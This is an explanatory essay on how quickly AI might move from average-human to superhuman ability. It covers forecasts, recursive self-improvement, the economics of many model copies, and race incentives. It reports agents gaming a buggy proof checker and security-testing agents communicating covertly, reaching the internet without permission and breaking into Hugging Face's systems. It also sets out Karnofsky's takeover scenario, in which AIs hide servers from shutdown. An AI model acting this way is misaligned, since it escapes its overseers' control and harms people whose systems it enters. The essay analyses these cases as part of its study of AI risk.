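| Recognising images | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 years |

The chess figure uses Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner is rated around 800 and the highest recorded human rating is 2,882. The program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

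The table measures the time from beginner level to the top, which is longer than the time from average level. The average chess player is rated about 1,500, so at a steady pace programs would have needed about 32 of the 49 years to get from there to the top. The median adult probably plays closer to beginner level, which would put the figure nearer to 49. The choice of reference population therefore affects both when the interval starts and how long it lasts.

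Some of the other figures are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives at least 33 years as the safer estimate, because nobody knows exactly how well the first programs played. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies partly on informed guesses about the 1980s. AI Impacts' StarCraft estimate (2020) stops at high professional level rather than superhuman.

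Image recognition looks like an exception, but its human baselines come from very few people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AI took three years to go from untrained to trained human performance. The untrained level is the median score of five people, all members of AI Impacts or their friends, which was 81% correct with five guesses per image. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator. A more talented person might have done better, in which case AI took longer than three years to cross the human range.

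Progress within these periods was also uneven. Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), recalls that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. By March 2016 one had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Programs had improved gradually for decades, and then a better method produced a leap within a few months.

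Alexander had found the narrow-band argument convincing, but AI Impacts' data changed his mind. One explanation he considered is that brains evolved for other purposes, so even good players use them inefficiently for chess. He compared this to owning a powerful gaming computer but having to build a calculator inside Minecraft to do any sums. That wouldn't explain why self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve to handle. He thought the data fitted best if people differ enormously in intelligence, perhaps as much as an average person differs from a mouse. AI might then take decades to cross the human range. But if evolution produced such large differences so quickly, intelligence may also be easy to scale up.

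### Do these records apply to general systems?

Most of the cases are board games, and small teams wrote many of the programs by hand. General systems learn from data, have far more funding and improve at many tasks at once. Learning systems crossed the human range in image recognition much faster than programs did in chess. OpenAI's recent jump on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that AI now crosses the range faster. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from these cases.

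The distance is also hard to measure for a general system, because its abilities cross the human range at different times. Suppose a system has ten abilities, and each takes three years to go from the median person's level to the best person's. They reach the median one per year from 2021 to 2030. The system reaches the median on most of them in 2026 and the best person's level on most of them in 2029, three years later. It doesn't match the best person on all ten until 2033. The interval is therefore seven years if the lower definition requires most tasks and the higher one requires all of them, even though each ability took only three.

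Machines have sometimes taken decades to cross the range of human performance, so the similar design of human brains does not guarantee a fast crossing. But this record is a poor basis for predicting how long the next crossing will take, especially if AI does part of the research.

### Recursive improvement, step by step

In a 1965 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good expected this recursive improvement to lead to an "intelligence explosion."

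Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, but the process could start earlier. Genewein and colleagues think AI could speed up AI research even if it is no better at it than people, since developers can run more researchers and run them faster. They describe three ways in which AI can improve AI:

- It can write better code and design better chips and training methods.
- It can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions, which become training data for the next model. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman in this way by learning from its own games.
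- Groups of AI systems can divide up work and use the resources they save to expand.

Whether this becomes an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, but using up the easiest ideas makes it come later. Suppose progress comes in equal steps and the first takes a year. If each step takes 25% longer than the last, ten steps take about 33 years. If each step instead takes 80% as long as the last, ten steps take about four and a half years, and the total never reaches five years however many steps follow. In theory, that leads to infinite progress in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to slow the process well before then, but nobody knows how soon.

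AI could also start speeding up AI research before any system meets the average-human threshold. A median adult can't do AI research, so a system that only matched the median adult wouldn't help much. But a system might be an excellent programmer and still not count as AGI because it fails at some everyday tasks. By the time developers fixed those weaknesses, AI might have been speeding up research for years, and superhuman performance could follow very soon after.

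Some evidence suggests that this has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing.

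Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely. Researchers also can't distinguish the two cases above from a single doubling, because AI could double the speed of research once and then struggle to do so again. They need to see whether the time between improvements shrinks or grows.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best public data series on the pace of AI progress. METR times skilled people as they complete tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

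Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 110 days. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Models would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months at the 110-day rate, or about three and a half years at the 210-day rate.

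Individual estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

Time horizons are also a poor guide to how a model ranks against people. A model with a 27-hour horizon can finish half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, but the horizon doesn't measure whether its work is better than the median programmer's or the best programmer's. A 50% success rate is also low for anyone who has to rely on the result.

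The tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, which makes it possible to train models on them very effectively. Models do worse where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgment, so these results are a reason to doubt that AI research as a whole will speed up as fast as programming.

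### Forecasts of the interval

| Source | Lower level | Higher level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | "Village idiot" | Einstein | Perhaps a month |
| Survey of AI researchers (2012–13) | Human-level AI | Far above every human in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Full AGI | 3 to 6 years |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Median 28.1 months, middle half 8 to 117 |
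| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace all of a company's programmers | Superintelligence | 1 to 1.75 years |

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted in 2025, reports a survey taken much earlier. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90% among people from a conference on AGI but 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

Shane Legg gives minimal AGI even odds of arriving by 2028. If it arrived that year, his estimate of three to six more years would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. According to The Decoder, he places a third level, superintelligence, above both. His forecast therefore covers progress from typical human performance to the best human performance, and clearly surpassing the best would take longer.

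On Metaculus, 357 people have forecast how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. Their answers vary widely, and the median of 28.1 months doesn't fit well with the site's other forecasts. Adding it to the site's September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the site's date for general AI, which should be easier to reach than superintelligence. Different people answered each question, and medians don't have to add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat 28.1 months as precise. The measured interval will also be shorter than the real one if nobody runs the tests for weak AGI until long after a system could pass them.

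### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a detailed model of how AI might go from automating programming to superintelligence. It uses four milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
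- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is far beyond that level.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. But nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the one based on programmers' speed. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. He expected that gain to double every five months, and thought the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times, or a gain of 19. Reaching that gain would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

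After that point, the model simulates how automated programming speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. It also accounts for limited computing power and the time it takes to train each new AI. The most important unknown is how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In a comment on an earlier version, the AI Futures Project reported that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence took one year with Kokotajlo's settings, and 1.75 years with the same settings except for Lifland's lower figure for research taste.

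The group's dates have moved a lot in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

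The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. In the typical simulation, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so it took about five more months to replace the best human teams. This interval doesn't quite measure a single system's progress, because a large number of fast AI researchers might outperform such a team without having better taste.

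These dates deserve less weight than the model's detail suggests. The forecasters couldn't establish why it had been so wrong, and discarding the simulations that missed doesn't correct whatever caused the error. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these depend on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures. None of the four milestones marks average-human performance. The model begins with AI that already replaces skilled programmers, so its short interval leaves out any earlier period in which AI matched ordinary people.

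### What could stretch the interval

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow AI down after AGI, along with what might offset each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
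| Method | Large pretrained neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers that need fewer experiments |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct experience, or many AI systems working together |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work well or fast enough | AI that helps to create tests and give feedback |
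| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues expect the growing difficulty of research to slow progress only slightly if AI can do the work of researchers. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But they estimate that better hardware, more investment and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Experiments would still take time, especially those that involve making chips or growing cells.

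The abstraction barrier could be more serious. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If they are right, models may quickly master what people already know and then slow down when they need ideas that nobody has had.

Evaluation becomes harder at about the same level. Experts can supply examples and correct mistakes while a system is worse than they are, but they are less able to judge work that is better than their own. Automated grading can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick.

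Both problems would have little effect between the median person and the best expert, and much more beyond that. AI could therefore go from average-human to expert level quickly, even if the step from expert to superhuman is slow. That second step should be fastest where a machine can score results without human help. Chess programs reached the top human rating in 2006 and had gained more than 650 points by 2020, because a machine can tell who won a game. Mathematics has proof checkers, which work well once people fix their bugs. Diplomacy, management and the choice of research directions have no comparable way to score results, so AI may remain near the level of the best people in those fields for much longer.

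## What many copies of a human-level system could do

An AI system that never exceeded human level could still change the world, because its owner could run very many copies of it quickly and cheaply. If this scale argument is right, companies and governments have reason to care about the average-human threshold even if AI then takes decades to outperform the best humans.

Training a model is a long and expensive computation that sets billions of internal numbers, and the developer pays for it once. Running the finished model takes far less computation, and anyone who has the numbers can copy them exactly. As Gubrud pointed out in 1997, a second copy can do everything the first can, whereas a second engineer needs another twenty years of upbringing and education. Copies also don't sleep, so one working at human speed can put in 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time workers.

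Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow as computers improve:

- They take in information and produce output faster. Current models can read several books in seconds.
- They think faster when they get more computing power.
- They can have much larger working memories, and they already memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
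- Their owners can copy them exactly, including whatever they have learned on the job, and can pause, store and restart them.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even share the raw adjustments they make while learning.

The copies' ability to share experience could matter most to an employer. If one copy spent Monday learning how a firm keeps its accounts, every copy might know by Tuesday. But a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make them.

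### How many copies?

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies of the first human-level system could run on the computation used to train it. He assumed that the system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The training computation could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, a little over 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

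Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the computation used for the same training run would be enough for only about 30 million copy-years. But he notes that using central estimates throughout would have raised his total, because they imply a later system that takes even more computation to train.

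Actual training runs are much smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Dividing 10^26 by 10^14 gives 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 copy-years, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

The smaller figure is misleading too. A copy-year is an amount of work, so if the training run lasted three months, the same hardware could run about 127,000 copies at once. Current models also seem to need less computation than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a word or piece of a word. At the pace of human thought, about eight tokens a second, that is 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, at most a twentieth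 of the 100 trillion (10^14) that Karnofsky assumed.

A more basic problem is that Karnofsky's method estimates the number of copies from the computation used in training. If developers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the method would give a tenth as many copies, even though the same chips could still run just as many. The real limit is the hardware available for running models, which companies build up over years to serve their customers.

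In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI used a median of 19 trillion. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure the output equals that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining these two ways of converting tokens to workers gave about 7 million.

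In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to estimate that one developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top AI researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

| Estimate | What it starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10^30 operations of training, 10^14 per second to run | About 300 million copy-years |
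| The same sum with a 2026 training run | 10^26 operations of training, 10^14 per second to run | About 32,000 copy-years |
| Epoch AI, by comparison with the brain | 10^25 operations a day, 10^15 per second for each brain | About 100,000 workers |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | 19 trillion tokens a day | About 7 million workers (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues | About 10 trillion tokens a day | 2 million to 200 million researchers |

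Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers is the best single figure here, but it could be off by a factor of more than 10 in either direction. It also covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Running the workers faster would reduce how many could run at once. The hardware for 7 million at human speed could instead run roughly 70,000 at a hundred times human speed.

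Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year. At that rate, 7 million workers in October 2025 would become 300 million by about the middle of 2027, as long as each one used no more computation than GPT-5. Karnofsky's total may therefore be about right within a few years, even though his method was wrong.

### What a copy costs to run

Millions of copies are useful only if they are affordable, and AI is already much cheaper than a person for work it can do. Epoch AI estimated that a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

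Genewein and colleagues project that the cost of running a model of given ability could fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which they round down to 4. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by about two-thirds. At the rounded rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices for a fixed level of performance on tests have recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

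The projection covers jobs that AI can do now. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why costs may fall less than projected. More advanced systems may need much more computation, and useful work may require the latest model. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI also helps attackers, so defenders would have to buy more of it. Developers may also use much of the new computing power for research instead of serving customers.

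The first human-level system could therefore be too expensive to copy widely. Suppose it costs $1,000 to do an hour's work. Hardly anyone would use it in place of an average person, so it would change little at first. If the cost fell fourfold each year, the same work would cost about $1 after five years. The scale argument would still hold, but the large effects would come years after the system met the definition of AGI.

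### More workers for the economy

The first claimed effect is much faster economic growth. The supply of workers limits how fast an economy can grow, and the human population can't double in a year, but companies have been doubling their stocks of AI chips. If those chips could do everything human workers do, the workforce could grow many times faster, and so could the economy. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models this process by linking the computing power available for AI to the share of work AI automates, the resulting output and the investment that pays for more computing power.

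Epoch AI concludes that current hardware could not cause explosive growth even if AI could fully replace people, because it could run the equivalent of only seven million workers and the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. The prediction of explosive growth is about what happens after several more years of growth in hardware.

The usual objection is that some tasks will still need people. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI can do 90 of them. Even if the copies did their share instantly and for free, people would still have to do the other 10 hours, so the same number of people could make at most ten times as much. Adding more copies wouldn't raise output past that limit.

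*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit in research, and the reasoning also applies to other work that combines many tasks. With unlimited computing power, *L* people can achieve at most *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

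| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The scale argument therefore depends much more on what share of tasks the system can do than on how well it does them. Raising that share from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit by at least ten, while doing the first 90% better doesn't raise it. A system that beat every expert at 90% of tasks would still face this limit, even though one that matched the median worker at every task would not. Definitions of AGI that require only "most" cognitive tasks therefore allow a large bottleneck, whatever percentile they set.

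Economists disagree about which tasks will remain for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on. Output then grows with computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computation that could replace the worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to this model and shows that if at least one essential physical task were impossible for AI at any price, people would still have essential work, even with unlimited computing power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself predicts that the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work. If AI did 99% of the work but people had to verify the results, their time would limit how much of that work anyone could safely use.

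A bottleneck doesn't have to be permanent, and growth to 10 or 100 times present output would transform the economy even if it stopped there. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which tasks that are hard to improve hold growth back, and one recent model in which explosive growth is still possible if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that we lack evidence about which tasks will be hardest for AI.

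### Adoption

The growth models mostly concern what AI could do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects will depend on how quickly people adopt it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they claim that no level of ability will lead to sudden economic change, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not alter anyone's plans.

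Narayanan and Kapoor reason from earlier technologies. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They expect that AGI, unlike a nuclear explosion, won't be obvious or have immediate effects. They add that people will move to work that AI can't yet do, and that the slowest sector will hold back long-run growth. Their wider framework, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the label allows for very large effects.

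Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter because they think it describes the state of the world as much as the AI. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so a laboratory test can't settle the question.

A defender of the scale argument can reply that human-level AI would be easier to adopt than electricity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but a system that could do whatever a remote worker does would fit into an existing job. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be such drop-in replacements. This disagreement is partly about definitions. A system that met Altman's standard, a median human one could hire as a co-worker, would require little reorganisation of the workplace almost by definition, while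 one that only met an average-human threshold on tests might require a great deal.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, had translated about 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. But a rewrite suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and the project's owners can adopt the result without asking anyone else.

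The effects across the economy are much smaller. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but this figure measures spending on AI rather than the benefits of using it. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of workers in the occupations most exposed to automation, such as bookkeeping. These workers used AI for three times as large a share of the tasks it could help with as people in less exposed jobs did, but still far less than they could have. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans reported on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

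These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than a prediction of sudden change. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because current systems still fail at many parts of most jobs, which would keep productivity gains small even if firms adopted AI instantly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something such as recursive improvement breaks the pattern. But he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

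### Do a million average minds equal one exceptional one?

Slow adoption matters least in AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even a few million artificial ones would be an enormous increase. The second claimed effect is that this workforce would greatly speed up discovery, first in AI and then in other fields.

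A million copies of the median adult couldn't do AI research, so the claim makes sense only if each copy at least matches a typical researcher, as "Competent AGI" would. Chan and colleagues note that even then, a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Whether many copies of a human-level system could solve a problem that one copy probably couldn't depends on the problem. Suppose a typical researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem in a year. If a million such researchers worked independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would solve it. A million copies that all reasoned the same way would try the same ideas, so their chance would stay close to one in a million. If the solution needs an idea that no typical researcher would ever have, no number of copies would be enough. Someone also has to recognise the right answer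 among a million attempts, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and very hard for a theory of history.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how far researchers can divide up their work. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

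Standard growth models ignore this limit and assume that enough extra researchers can make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. If these tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, progress may take longer to speed up without limit, or it may only settle at a higher steady rate. Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce a technological explosion. He also expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training.

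Research also needs experiments, which use the same chips as the copies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. They largely could in its basic model, but hardly at all in a version that accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments. If the second version is right, a company that doubled its artificial researchers without adding hardware for experiments would gain very little.

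*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the number of artificial researchers and their abilities both have to keep growing. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks, the work left to humans limits progress. If it becomes more capable but no cheaper, the number of artificial researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential progress because new ideas become harder to find.

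Tests of agent teams give some early evidence. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams that usually had two to five extra workers.

| Setup | Average score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.52 to 0.58 | $0.24 to $0.38 | 1.9 to 2.5 minutes |
| Team | 0.56 to 0.64 | $0.78 to $2.55 | 2.6 to 7.6 minutes |

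The best team of agents scored about 10% higher than the best single agent, at more than three times the cost and twice the time. One team scored lower than the best single agent. For these tasks, a company would often do better to give each agent a separate job than to have several agents share one.

Larger teams on longer problems may do better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers more than 8,000 runs, with teams of up to 100 agents, and its results favour teams as a way to use extra computing power. But the researchers tried single teams of 16 or more on only four tasks, with at most five runs for each size. One team of 100 needed 140 high-end chips for 12 hours, 100 of them just to test the agents' work, so checking can take as much hardware as doing the work. Nobody has yet run such an experiment with a million agents, or even ten thousand.

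These results suggest that many typical researchers can match an exceptional one when they can divide a problem into separate parts or test many guesses with little effort. They give little reason to expect this when progress depends on a single unusual idea. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. But they leave open how much near-identical models would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from specialisation and differences between their members.

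### Errors that every copy shares

Copies of a model also share its mistakes. A bank's 1,000 loan officers make different mistakes, so one may approve an applicant whom another wrongly rejected. If the bank used 1,000 copies of one model instead, every copy might wrongly reject the same applicant.

Shared errors also make it harder for copies to check one another. If two people each miss 10% of the mistakes in a document, and their oversights are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Two identical copies given the same instructions might miss nearly the same 10%, so the second review would add cost but catch few more mistakes. This makes human checking more valuable and worsens the bottleneck that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes.

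Trammell considers the similarity of current models a severe limitation for research. A hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr, because the copies would share the same biases. Trammell expects the problem to shrink, since developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain and could eventually build AI teams that are more varied than human ones. Developers can already give copies different instructions or combine models from several companies. Copying also helps, because once someone corrects an error, the correction can go to every copy at once.

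### Power through numbers

The third claimed effect is on power. Karnofsky uses his estimate of 300 million copies to argue that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. He assumes they are hostile and asks only whether they would win. Bostrom and others had already described how a superintelligence might overpower people through better plans and inventions, but Karnofsky argues that large numbers of human-level AIs would be enough.

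In his scenario, the AIs outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than 1,000 to one and the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. They earn money from software and financial trading, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. Some obtain servers that humans can't shut down, perhaps by recruiting people to rent property or by making a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. They use these servers as a base to develop weapons or take over other people's equipment.

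Karnofsky answers several objections. AIs without bodies could hire people and operate machines remotely. He thinks anyone would worry about a huge, skilled population on another planet, even if it could attack only through the internet. Having many companies and governments with their own AIs would not help if the AIs sided with one another. There would probably be warning signs, but revolutions have those too and can still turn into open fighting very quickly. Strict limits on the number of copies would not remove the danger either, because a single AI that escaped could rent computers and multiply.

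This argument depends on what "human-level" means. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader, which is an expert threshold in most respects. Three hundred million copies of the median adult would find it much harder to break into secure computers or design weapons, so the scenario doesn't show that average-human AI could defeat humanity.

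In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, who can take ten actions for every one that humans take. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Like his definition of powerful AI, the example combines large numbers with exceptional ability, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

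Karnofsky's scenario also leaves out most of the politics. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, around a tenth of the world's annual output. Only governments could have paid for that, and their rivals would have noticed and tried to copy, steal or sabotage the system. A government might also have used the copies for surveillance or weapons rather than for making money. Real training runs are so much smaller that the objection about cost is now much weaker. The objection about rivalry still applies, but rivalry doesn't make the scenario any safer, because governments that feared attack might build fortified AI sites with their own power supplies, which would also protect a hostile AI from being shut down.

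Putting hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year would also be difficult. Somebody would have to divide up the work, and new machines and medicines need prototypes, trials and approval. These difficulties are a good objection to the predicted economic boom but a weaker one to the predicted takeover. A group of AIs that wanted to seize power would need far fewer than 300 million members if it could hide, copy itself and recruit human allies.

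Narayanan and Kapoor object that arguments like Karnofsky's confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power depends on the money, accounts and machines people let it control. They expect businesses to avoid using AI without proper oversight because failures are expensive, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. Karnofsky instead expects companies to give AI control of more and more equipment because doing so is profitable.

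AI can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence against relying on restricted access alone, and against the idea that many copies would struggle to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that copies could defeat a state. The agents had specialised hacking skills rather than average human ones, and they didn't have to earn money, hold property or survive once people started looking for them.

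## How the threshold changes the incentives in a race

If the first human-level system gave its owner millions of artificial workers, every rival would have some reason to want it first. How hard they race and how many precautions they drop depend on what they think the winner gains and the others lose. A definition of AGI can change what companies and governments try to build, and what they expect to happen if someone else builds it first.

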